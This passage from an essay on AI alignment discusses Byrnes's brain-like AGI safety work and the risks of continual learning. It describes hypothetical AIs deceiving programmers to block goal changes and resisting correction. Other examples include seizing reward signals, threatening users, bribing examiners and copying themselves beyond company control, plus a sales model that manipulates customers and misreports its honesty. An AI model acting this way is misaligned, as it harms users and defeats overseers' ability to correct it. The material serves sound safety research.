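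3. The world model keeps learning to predict what the child sees and hears, whether or not a reward follows. It acquires concepts of sweets, shops and grandparents.
4. More rewards attach value to the concept of sweets. Some of this value spreads to things that lead to sweets, such as a visit to the grandparents.
5. The child can now imagine asking Grandmother for sweets. The value function rates the idea highly, so the child asks.
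6. One day the child eats far too many and feels sick. The steering part sends a negative reward, and the idea of eating lots of sweets becomes less attractive.

The child wants sweets long before it can understand nutrition. When it learns about nutrition, that knowledge is just another fact about the world until something gives it value. An AI that acquired other desires before learning what its developers wanted would be in the same position. In *The technical alignment problem*, another chapter of the series, Byrnes writes that credit can only go to concepts in the world model, and that early in training there are none.

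This sequence resembles Wheaton's worst case, in which a proxy comes first, but two of its steps make it less bad. First, the world model learns by prediction, so unlike MuZero's, it can acquire concepts unrelated to reward. Second, rewards keep changing the value function, so a better desire can replace an early one. The sequence is therefore closer to the case in which understanding and goals develop together, which Wheaton conjectured to be fairly safe.

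The system's safety depends on how long the correction continues. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Byrnes says developers would therefore have to rely on two safety arguments in turn. The first is that the system's early motives are random, but it is too incompetent to protect them. The second, needed once the system is competent enough to do so, is that it wants its developers to be able to correct it. If it becomes competent while its desires are still crude, it may keep them.

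### A reward function written in code

Language models get many of their habits by copying people, but Byrnes expects a brain-like system to get its desires from reward alone. Its programmers would have to write the reward function, and the system would learn from what the code rewards, even if they intended something else. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for instance, an AI agent was supposed to follow the course, but it learned to spin in circles because that earned more points.

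The programmers face the same obstacle as the genome. They cannot write "reward honesty", because a system that learns from scratch has no concept of honesty when the program starts, and nobody knows where it will store the concept later. So the order of learning causes trouble even before the system has any goals, because the reward function has to work before the concepts it should refer to exist.

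A supervisor could press a button whenever the system did what the supervisor intended. But the system might come to want the button pressed, and Byrnes warns that it could torture the supervisor to get it pressed. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem, because a system can understand an intention without sharing it. Byrnes borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created us and meant us to eat our children, but made a mistake. We would understand their intention and still refuse to let them correct the mistake.

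Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers might include into three kinds:

- *Drives that intelligence may require.* A system that knows nothing probably needs curiosity in order to learn. It may also need a drive to pay attention to people and language, or it might spend forever looking for patterns in clouds. Newborn babies seem to have something similar for faces and speech.
- *Other human drives.* These include hunger, fear of spiders, sympathy and guilt.
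- *Drives that no animal has.* A company might reward its system for increasing the company's bank balance or inventing a better solar cell.

Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity because they need it, and goals such as a higher bank balance because they want the results. Sympathy would be missing unless someone worked out how it functions in the brain and persuaded developers to add it. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, as evidence that intelligence doesn't require sympathy. He guesses that compassion and the wish to follow norms take up the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the human genome, but nobody knows what those lines are.

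Even curiosity could be dangerous in a powerful system. A system curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. Developers could switch the drive off once the system had learned to seek information as a means to other goals. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on systems that could already be trying to deceive them.

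Today's developers also deal with bad reward functions by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. Byrnes thinks this will keep working, and keep producing impressive demonstrations, until a system can foresee being switched off or changed. Suppose a system wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to change its goal. It imagines allowing the change and predicts that a cure would become less likely, so its value function gives that plan a low score and the system rejects it. It then imagines deceiving the programmer, and that plan scores higher.

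### Wrong rewards and misjudged plans

The boat's reward function gave points for something the developers didn't want. Byrnes calls this *outer misalignment*. The other failure, *inner misalignment*, happens when the value function misjudges how much reward a plan would bring. For example, suppose Tessa punches a man who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. He may flinch the next time he sees Jessa, because his brain has attached the pain to the wrong person.

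A value function can also go wrong without any such mistake, because the same history of rewards fits many different desires, such as a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught. The desire for reward itself always fits the history perfectly. These desires lead to different actions when the system thinks of something new, such as hacking into its own reward function. Like the critic in LeCun's design, the value function then has to evaluate an unfamiliar plan, and it does so by comparing parts of the plan with old thoughts. It is least equipped to evaluate new ideas, which are what make an intelligent system useful.

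Byrnes nevertheless thinks that many researchers worry about inner misalignment in the wrong places. In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers moved the coin after learning had stopped. A brain-like system would keep learning while in use, so if it ran past the coin and got no reward, its value function would start to change. He sees two exceptions. Some actions, such as permanently editing the reward function, leave no chance to learn from the mistake. And a system may avoid an experience that would change its desires, as people refuse a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

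These two failures can't simply be fixed one at a time. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, it would give a very high value to a plan to seize control of the reward signal. Any error in predicting reward, however, would make the system inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that developers should want the value function to match their intentions, even where this makes it worse at predicting reward.

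Nearly all current reward functions depend only on what an agent does or on the state of the world. Byrnes believes that such rewards always lead to serious misalignment in a brain-like system, which he admits is a bold claim. He places his hopes in rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking. He argues that the steering part of the brain gets some of this information because parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict the steering part's signals from thoughts. A drive might then respond to the thought of a friend in pain, for example, without containing the concept of a friend. But he has not found a reward function of this kind that he trusts.

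### Programmers choose the drives

Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks the analogy with evolution makes the problem look harder than it is. Natural selection favoured genes that produced certain drives, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. A mismatch could arise at either step. For example, a taste for sugar doesn't always lead to behaviour that helps reproduction, and a person with that taste may come to want one brand of chocolate rather than sugar in general.

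Engineers would write the reward function themselves, so only the step from drives to desires would remain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the program for training an agent to play Pac-Man, and a human lifetime to the training run. Engineers write that program, so they take the place of evolution.

He says only that one step is "probably better" than two. Programmers can deliberately choose a drive for its effect on desires, which natural selection could not do. But natural selection acted on drives over an enormous number of lifetimes, and an early mistake didn't end the process. Programmers may have far fewer attempts with systems powerful enough to resist correction. Direct control over the reward function also helps only if someone knows what to write in it.

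Byrnes's other reason for hope is that a system could have desires that are not *consequentialist*. A consequentialist desire is about how the world will be after an action, often long after. Such desires make an agent effective but also dangerous, because they give it a reason to seek power. Other desires are about the action itself. Someone who wants to be a good friend, for example, may put a lot of intelligence and imagination into it without treating friendship as a means to some future state of the world.

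An AI with no desires about the future would achieve little, and a less cautious competitor would soon outdo it. But Byrnes thinks a powerful AI could have a mixture of both kinds of desire, as people do. He considers three reasons someone might give for doubting this:

- AIs that care only about outcomes might defeat the others. Byrnes replies that an AI could gain a decisive lead without caring only about outcomes, and could then keep any rivals from appearing.
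- An AI's desires about outcomes might crush its other desires when it reflected on them. He thinks this is probably wrong, though he isn't certain. An AI that really wanted to be a good friend would use its intelligence to be one, and would have no reason to look for loopholes.
- Training might favour systems that care only about outcomes, because they score best. He thinks this describes a real danger for brain-like AI, but one that comes from the usual sort of reward function, which judges only behaviour and results.

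His answer to the danger from training therefore depends on the same undiscovered reward function as his hope for kindness. If nobody finds it, people's mixed motives give little reassurance about a system that developers train on results.

### Giving value to a concept

In his 2023 plan, Byrnes proposes that developers wait until the system has the right concept and then make the system want it, rather than rely on a reward function to produce the right desire. He asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire tells them, at an impressionable age, that the moon is wonderful. They might start to collect moon-themed cards, apply to become astronauts, and fiercely oppose anyone who wanted to blow the moon up. At first, only the value their brains attach to the concept of the moon needs to have changed.

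As a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of each concept and wᵢ is its share of the thought. Suppose the thought of hanging up a moon poster is 50% about the moon, 30% about posters and 20% about the wall. If posters have a value of 1 and the moon and the wall have a value of 0, the whole thought has a value of 0.3. If someone raises the moon's value to 10, the thought's value rises to 5.3, and hanging up the poster may seem more attractive than going out to dinner.

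For an AI, the plan has three stages:

1. Developers train the system until its world model contains a good concept of what they want it to care about. Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as his example. A system that has met enough human language should have this concept, because it needs it to understand the phrase.
2. They find where the system represents the concept. They could record which artificial neurons become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", then study those neurons to check that they have found the right thing.
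3. They edit the value function so that the concept has a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

Byrnes's plan would deliberately restore the favourable order, since the system would understand human flourishing before it cared about it. Fine-tuning needs training cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy. Under Byrnes's plan, developers choose the concept themselves, but they need similar cases when they look for the neurons that represent it. The neurons they find might instead represent "a person saying 'human flourishing'" or "a person saying it in a video", and developers could discover the mistake only by testing a case where these differ from actual flourishing.

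Byrnes points out that helpfulness would be a harder concept to find than flourishing, though it might seem a safer target. Videos can show people flourishing, but the thought "I am being sincerely helpful" occurs only when the system is sincerely helpful, and developers could not tell from its behaviour whether it was pretending. Someone who wanted a model to follow directions within ethical limits, as in Wheaton's argument, would have the same difficulty.

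### When to make the edit

Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. One difficulty is that the system needs drives such as curiosity to learn, so by the time it has the concept of human flourishing, it will probably want other things as well. Developers also have to make the edit after the system understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes suggests keeping the system isolated, or starting with a period when it only watches and predicts, but he cannot say how long the opportunity would last.

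A commenter on the plan raised an objection that makes the timing harder. Byrnes had said that a moon lover would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and decide to believe it was the moon, because that plan would score badly by the moon lover's current values. The commenter answered that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil into their arms to imitate muscle, and people who say they value harmony often just avoid arguments. Someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one can, in practice, care only about the shape of the mouth.

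Byrnes replied that people can care about things they will never see. That is true, but people still need an accurate concept of those things, which was the commenter's main point. If developers edit the value function early, the system may end up caring about a crude concept of flourishing, but waiting for its concept to improve gives it more time to become capable of stopping them.

The same commenter worried less than Byrnes about an AI's initial desires and expected a system's desires to become more coherent as it grew more powerful. Byrnes was not reassured, because an AI that released a plague and later regretted it would already have done the harm.

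The edit could also work and still produce odd results. In the simple model, a moon poster becomes attractive because it involves the moon. Similarly, a system might be drawn to pictures of flourishing people as well as to actual flourishing. It might also prevent people from changing themselves very much, because the result would no longer look like *human* flourishing. Byrnes describes the concept of human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations, and he can't predict which of them would guide the system. He also doesn't know what the system would care about if it learned more and those associations no longer fit together.

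Setting all other values to zero creates a further problem, because a system that saw no value in charging its battery would have to work out each time that charging would eventually help people to flourish. Byrnes doubts that a real system could do this for everything it does. The brain seems to solve the problem by letting useful habits acquire some value of their own, and developers could let the system do the same. But the system might then come to value the habits for their own sake, perhaps more than it valued people's flourishing.

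Another commenter mentioned a similar experiment in which Anthropic researchers strengthened a Claude model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form, and it brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question. This shows that developers can find a concept inside a trained network and change behaviour by adjusting it. But making a concept more active is different from making the model value it, and the result looked more like an obsession than a goal. It's also easier to check that a feature represents a famous bridge than that it represents human flourishing.

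*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more positive, and counts Byrnes's proposal among the two most specific and practical that its author has found. It also concedes that plenty could go wrong and that nobody has tested the proposal. Byrnes has not become more confident in it. His review of his year's work, *My AGI safety research* (2025), says that the plan has "severe issues" that may have no solution. He particularly dislikes how it fits with a system that keeps learning, because it changes the system's desires once, in the hope that they will stay good.

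### Is the brain really like this?

Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes gives a summary of the debate, which he admits is a caricature, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his side, along with Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who contrast an old brain with a new one. He says his opponents include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised mental modules into the cortex. Other opponents compare the newborn cortex to a pretrained network.

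Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part, and its author expects the way the second trains the first to be important for aligning AI. Byrnes's evidence includes comparisons between species. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the parts he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible intelligence needs a large telencephalon, but they don't show that the region starts out blank.

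If the evolutionary psychologists are right, children have some concepts, perhaps including ideas about other people, before they have much experience. Their drives could then attach to these concepts from the start, so human values would develop in a more favourable order than Byrnes thinks. An AI that began with random parameters would not have that advantage. The objection therefore casts doubt on Byrnes's account of people but gives no reason to think the systems he worries about are safer.

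A different criticism concerns planning. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants princess cake and plans to order it. *Social agency* (2026) argues that this person has learned from other people to associate hunger with ordering food, and is not using a world model to plan. If much of what people do is like this, human competence relies on culture more than Byrnes allows, and an AI that matched it might have to absorb human habits too. But on Byrnes's account of human imitation, a system without social drives might not pick up those habits. People also have to plan sometimes, since the first people to land on the moon could not have learned how by copying someone who had done it.

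### What human kindness shows

Byrnes traces compassion and the love of justice, like hunger, to the steering part. He notes that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never fight for justice. This shows that an algorithm like MuZero needs a reward, but not that the brain is such an algorithm. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and social behaviour, much as other groups control aggression. He expects researchers to find the same in people.

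If he is right, human beings are some evidence that drives and learning can produce kindness even when the drives come first. A baby has social instincts long before it knows what another person is, and many babies grow up to care about others. This supports Wheaton's conjecture that a goal and an understanding of it can develop together. It also suggests that, instead of editing the value function, developers could work out how human social drives function and write something similar into an AI's reward function. Byrnes calls human kindness an existence proof for this approach. He argues that sufficiently human-like AIs can presumably build a good future if people can, and that if people can't, we are doomed whatever we do.

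Human kindness is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was a by-product of evolution. We also approve of it partly because evolution gave us the values we judge it by. Human kindness shows that one particular set of drives can produce kind people, but not that designers could choose a goal in advance and find drives that lead to it. Having that one example may be enough if the designers want human kindness and can copy the drives accurately.

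Byrnes worries most that the drives may produce good behaviour only in human conditions. People think at human speed, live among others whose approval they need, and rarely have the power to ignore everyone else. He suspects an AI would need similar conditions for as long as it ran, and he doubts developers could provide them. At the end of 2025 he still did not know what would happen if someone built an AI with something like human social instincts, and he planned to work on this in 2026.

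### The five features

| Feature | Brain-like system with a coded reward | The same system under Byrnes's 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No: desires begin to form while the world model is nearly empty | Yes, if developers make the edit in time |
| Human concepts | Yes, if it has to predict people and language | Yes: the plan depends on them |
| Imitation | No | No |
| Goals in words | No: the reward function is code | Partly: words help developers to find the concept |
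| Light reward training | No: reward shapes nearly all skilled behaviour | No: the behaviour comes from planning towards the edited value |

Language models learn about the world before they acquire goals, and they also tend to copy people. A system built under this plan would learn in the same order but have no tendency to copy people, so Wheaton's argument and Byrnes's lead to different expectations about it. On Wheaton's view, a system that understood human flourishing before it began to value it would have avoided the main route to deception. Byrnes credits imitation for most of the good behaviour of language models, and he sees the edited system as an alien agent, unlike any that has ever existed.

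## Systems that never stop learning

Byrnes's plan would set a system's desires once, but the system would keep learning for as long as it ran. Most of today's language models avoid this difficulty because developers stop training them before release. *Continual learning*, meaning lasting learning from experience while a system is in use, would remove this separation between training and use. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants to build agents that learn everything from their own experience. Other researchers want to let a pretrained language model keep changing after its release. Sutton's agents would never have the favourable order, in which a system learns about the world before it acquires goals. The language model would have it for concepts learned in pretraining, but not for those it forms later, because by then it already has an objective.

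### A world too big to learn in advance

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton finds current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Sutton wants an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

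Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and will remain so however fast computers improve. For example, an agent running a delivery business can't store everything about every road, driver and customer. It has to approximate, and an approximation that suits this month's traffic may be wrong next month. Sutton and Javed conclude, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that an agent must keep updating its approximations and that no simulator can replace the world.

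A rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, is that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained in varied enough simulations might have little left to learn when it reached the real world.

If Sutton is right, no system can finish learning about the world before it gets goals. Developers could at most make sure that its world model covered people and their values by then. They would also have to worry about what the system forgets. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) treats continual learning as tracking a changing world, and judges a learner by its current errors rather than its memory of old tasks. By that measure, a small agent may benefit from forgetting whatever it hasn't needed lately. But an agent may rarely need its restraints. If someone asks for a forged reference once a year, an agent that adapts closely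 to its daily work might lose the habit of refusing.

### How an Oak agent makes its own goals

Oak stands for "options and knowledge". An Oak agent starts with no specific knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. It builds its own concepts in a repeating cycle of five steps, which Sutton sets out in the abstract of a conference talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. An agent that keeps house might go through them like this:

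1. It creates a feature, a pattern worth noticing, such as water coming to the boil.
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that gets the water to boil.
4. It learns a model of the option: how long boiling takes and what else changes meanwhile.
5. It plans with that model, so it can think about boiling water without working out every movement of its arm.

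In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that designers may build in some knowledge, but that the agent must also be able to "get more complex" while it runs.

Every part of the agent learns all the time, which is hard for neural networks. A network that learns a series of tasks tends to forget the early ones, and it gradually loses its ability to learn new ones. Sutton's group developed *continual backpropagation* mainly to prevent that loss of ability. A new network's random parameters give it a varied set of units to build on, but long training reduces that variety. Continual backpropagation estimates how much each unit contributes and occasionally gives a few of the least useful ones new random parameters. Sutton says the ideas behind it can also cure forgetting. Oak also gives each parameter its own learned step size, which controls how far one update can move it.

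A language model can learn what a kettle is without having any use for one, but an Oak agent turns each concept into a subgoal almost as soon as it forms it. It chooses among these subgoals according to the reward it has pursued from the start. It might form a concept of its owner's permission because chores go more smoothly with it, then learn how to get it, which could include pestering the owner or asking when the owner is distracted. Wheaton conjectured that understanding and goals can safely develop together if training keeps penalising proxies. Somebody would have to supply those penalties for as long as an Oak agent ran.

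### A reward that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton (2025) also describe how people might steer agents that learn from a single stream of experience lasting years. Silver and Sutton want the agents' rewards to measure results. At present, an expert typically judges an AI's cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake, so the AI cannot discover a recipe better than the expert can appreciate. A "grounded" reward would come from people who had tasted the cake.

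Silver and Sutton allow for systems that start from human knowledge. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from around 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. They also suggest that an agent could use a language model when it plans.

An agent that maximised one measured quantity, such as its user's daily steps, would not be much use for anything else. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function that is itself a neural network and changes with the user's requests. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A simple version would be a weighted sum:

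r = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

Here each s is a measured signal and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximise r, while a separate process adjusts the weights to increase the satisfaction that the user reports. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and they expect a little human feedback to guide a lot of independent learning.

They think this could make agents safer. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also say that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems trained on less human data may be harder to interpret.

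Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that a capable agent could raise the fitness score by threatening to kill its user for not exercising, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could amass money and bribe the examiner. He expects every choice of weights to reward behavior like this, so a clever way of choosing them doesn't help. Rewarding the user's satisfaction has the same problem, because an agent can force the user to give good feedback.

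A reward that covered only the next hour would give the agent less reason to seize control. But Byrnes notes that the agent would also lose the ability to carry out long plans, which is one of the proposal's main attractions.

Byrnes had to guess at the details of the proposal, and his examples don't prove that every possible reward network would fail. His objection is still strong, because Silver and Sutton rely on correcting the reward after something goes wrong. By then the agent has been pursuing the faulty reward, and an agent that can foresee the correction has a reason to prevent it. User feedback could reveal cases where the intended goal differs from a proxy, but only after the proxy had become the agent's objective.

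### Language models that change after release

A continually learning language model would start from a much better position because it would already have been pretrained and fine-tuned. When Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* surveyed the field in early 2026, developers froze leading models' parameters at release, so telling a chatbot that it had done well did not change the network. If a chatbot seemed to remember a user, it was because software had saved notes and added them to its prompt.

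Researchers have several ways to go further. *Low-rank adaptation* adds a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. Google's Titans design has a memory module that changes its parameters when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, also from Google, has layers that change at different speeds, so the fast layers can learn new information while the slow ones retain old knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

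Some companies already train their models on data from everyday use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on data from real users and updates it as often as every five hours. The model still doesn't learn from each conversation as it happens, but this is much closer to that than a new release every few months.

In July 2026 researchers published a comparison of eight adaptation methods on new subjects and on facts that had changed since training. Methods that rewrite the model's prompt learned each new stage quickly but did worse on later tasks. Methods that train the model to match a better-informed version of itself accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the prompt saved computing power but did little to improve learning of new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed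 facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

The comparison measured knowledge and skill, not values. But it gives developers a reason to use reinforcement learning when a model has to keep up with a changing world. Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of current language models partly to how little reinforcement learning has changed them.

### Six months running a firm

Suppose a furniture wholesaler puts a language model in charge of sales for six months. Its developers have trained it to follow directions within ethical limits. Each night, software updates the model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat whatever raised profits that day.

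In the first week, a manager asks the model to forge a safety certificate. The model refuses because it learned about forgery in the favourable order: pretraining taught it the concept, and fine-tuning then connected its behaviour to that concept.

By the third month, the model has found that certain shops place larger orders after a slightly late delivery followed by a personal apology and a small refund. It forms a concept of these shops, which we can call "warm accounts", because the concept helps it predict profits. The nightly updates then train it to delay their deliveries on purpose. Pretraining taught the model what people think of forgery, but not what they think of delaying deliveries to warm accounts, because nobody had written about such accounts.

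Most people would call this manipulation. The model also has this concept and may recognise the delays as an example. If so, the old concept keeps it from misusing the new one. But the nightly updates favour versions of the model that don't make the connection, which also becomes harder to make when a new concept is built out of other new concepts. If the owner asked in the sixth month whether the model treats customers honestly, it might sincerely say yes, because it never learned to apply its idea of honesty to warm accounts.

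The model learned this new concept in the opposite order from the one Wheaton hopes for. It already had an objective when it learned about warm accounts, and it learned about them because they served that objective. It may learn what the owner would think of them only later, or never.

Drift can matter even when the change from one night to the next is too small to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the released model would take a certain dishonest shortcut once in a thousand opportunities, and that each nightly update makes this 3.5% more likely than the night before. After 180 nights, the model would take the shortcut nearly half the time (0.1% × 1.035¹⁸⁰ ≈ 49%).

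### How goals might drift

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares an AI's on-the-job training to the way work changes people. People who earn more by billing more hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Developers can remove harmful incentives from the training data and add examples of good behaviour before release, but afterwards the data comes from the work. One research team has already trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while hiding the signs that an AI had done it.

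Goals may also change when a model thinks about them. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may decide that one of them always comes first. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they begin with ordinary moral views and become utilitarians, which may lead them to care more widely about animals or to conclude that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering.

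A change of concepts can have a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A model that cared about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness, as people imagine it, doesn't exist. It might then keep caring about the same beings, find something else to value, or stop valuing anything.

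A frozen model can also reason its way to such a conclusion, but the conclusion disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a model that keeps learning can retain it. If many copies share a memory or an update, one copy's conclusion can reach all the others.

Byrnes thinks the danger is greatest in systems that invent ideas. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that open-ended learning will bring severe alignment problems of its own, because such a system generates ideas, keeps the ones that make sense, and builds more ideas on top of them. Each round changes the system's abilities and its picture of the world, so it moves further from the state in which its developers tested it. The same has happened with humans, whose drive to explore once sent our ancestors over the next hill and now keeps some people indoors playing video games, which someone testing those ancestors would not have predicted.

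Optimists answer that values can carry over to new situations more easily than skills do. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. A model that understands what people want could apply that understanding to inventions nobody has thought of yet, and could ask when it was unsure. Byrnes doubts that a model's good motives would survive repeated changes in the concepts they depend on, though he accepts that people can supervise an AI much more closely than anything supervised human evolution.

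### Does learning in use correct the model or corrupt it?

Wheaton expects training after release to push a model in the same direction as training before it. If the model already aims at the intended goal, further feedback should make its idea of that goal more precise. This is plausible when feedback after release scores the same thing as the original training did. A company could arrange this by having reviewers rate a sample of the model's work and updating the model on their ratings. The wholesaler's feedback doesn't meet this condition. Its updates reward profit, so delaying a delivery on purpose lowers the model's score only if a customer notices and leaves.

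Hubinger has argued that learning during use changes little for a deceptive model until it can do something irreversible. As long as its trainers can still correct it, the model has a reason to keep behaving well, so there is nothing for continued training to correct. Once it can take an irreversible action, such as copying itself to a computer outside the company's control, correction comes too late. On this view, continual learning mostly extends how long the model has to pretend.

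Hubinger's argument is about a model that is already deceptive, and Wheaton's is about one that is already well aligned. Neither covers the wholesaler's model, which began with good aims and picked up a bad habit through a concept it learned after training ended. Wheaton could reply that the owner's objections would correct the habit, and they might if the owner found out about warm accounts.

Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's good behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training. Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a purely pretrained model by training it on a small collection of web text. But both results come from short, separate rounds of training in which nobody tried to preserve the model's values, so they don't show what months of use would do to a model whose developers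 were monitoring it for drift.

Developers could repeat the safety training as often as they update the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training each day before the model goes back into use. Developers would also have to repeat their tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once a model learns in use, according to Transformer. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a programming assistant. Its developers currently train it, freeze it, test it and release it, so users get the version that passed, but if it kept learning after release, they would be using a version that nobody had tested.

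AI companies have said little in public about the risk of misalignment spreading during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discusses this risk for a particular model.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

The outlook would be better if a language model could keep learning without any change to its parameters, because the parameters store what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning. Language models imitate people, who learn continually, so a model might pick up this ability too. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a model can't acquire it by imitation.

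Byrnes imagines training a language-model-style network to predict another program's moves as that program learns to play the video game Breakout. The program starts with random parameters and adjusts them over a million steps. The researchers then freeze the network's parameters. Byrnes says that the frozen network may copy moves like those it has seen, but it won't go on to discover better strategies, as the program would. To do that, its temporary activity would have to reproduce what millions of changes to the program's parameters would achieve.

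For the same reason, Byrnes doubts that long prompts and notes are enough. Suppose developers train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The model has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors. But its parameters never change, so it reads the books afresh each time it produces a token. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, whereas a person could after months of study, because study changes the brain. Nobody has run this experiment. A model that solved difficult problems with familiar concepts would not refute him, since he claims only that the model couldn't build a large structure of new concepts.

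Readers raised several objections:

- **Notes can carry understanding forward.** A model can work out part of an idea, write a clear explanation, and start from that explanation when it reads its notes. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch.
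- **The limit belongs to the network and not to imitation.** A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of reasoning per token. A network with a large internal state that it could keep updating might do better. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could train such a network in practice.
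- **AI research may not need many new concepts.** Models already know a great deal of mathematics and computer science, so they might automate much of the research without inventing a new field.
- **Some experiments seem to show imitation producing learners.** In one, a network that had watched another system learn seemed to improve faster than its teacher. Byrnes objected that it had probably seen the teacher's later, better play. The reader who had cited the experiment agreed that one of its graphs didn't show what they had thought.

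The objection about notes seems the most important for alignment. If it is right, a model could do much of its learning in ordinary language that people could read. The wholesaler's owner might find a note about warm accounts and object before the model had built a sales strategy on them. The model would then learn what people think of its new concept before relying on it, which is roughly the favourable order again. But bad ideas could also spread through written notes, because a file is easier for a model to copy than its own parameters.

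If Byrnes is right, a model that keeps inventing concepts will need a separate learning algorithm that changes its parameters. He thinks this algorithm would need some measure of success, or its learning would go wrong. He expects that, after enough of this learning, pursuing that measure would dilute the kindness the model got from imitating people.

### The five features

| Feature | Oak agent | "Era of Experience" agent | Language model that keeps learning |
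|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No: it pursues reward from the start | Only if it starts from a pretrained model | Yes for concepts from pretraining, no for later ones |
| Human concepts | Only those it learns from dealing with people | Some, from users and from any language model it uses | Yes, but its new concepts may have no human equivalent |
| Imitation | No | Little, though it may start from human examples | Yes, but reward in use may dilute it |
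| Goals in words | No | Partly: the reward network responds to requests | Yes, though new concepts may have no words |
| Light reward training | No | No | At first, but less so the longer reward updates continue |

The developer of a continually learning language model could truthfully say at its release that the model had learned about the world before it got goals. That statement would become less informative as the model learned more on the job.

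## Language models given values during pretraining

Developers can also mix the stages by adding text about good conduct to pretraining, or even by using rewards during it. The model still learns mainly by predicting text, but it no longer learns about the world first and its trainers' values afterwards. This lets researchers test whether the order matters. If optimism depends on the order, mixing the stages should make models worse. If it depends on the human concepts in the text, mixing should do little harm, and adding well-chosen text should help.

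### Marking text as good or bad

The idea goes back to experiments that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) described in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with only 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, and badly formatted code. Software scored each sentence or line of the training text for one of these faults, and the researchers compared standard pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

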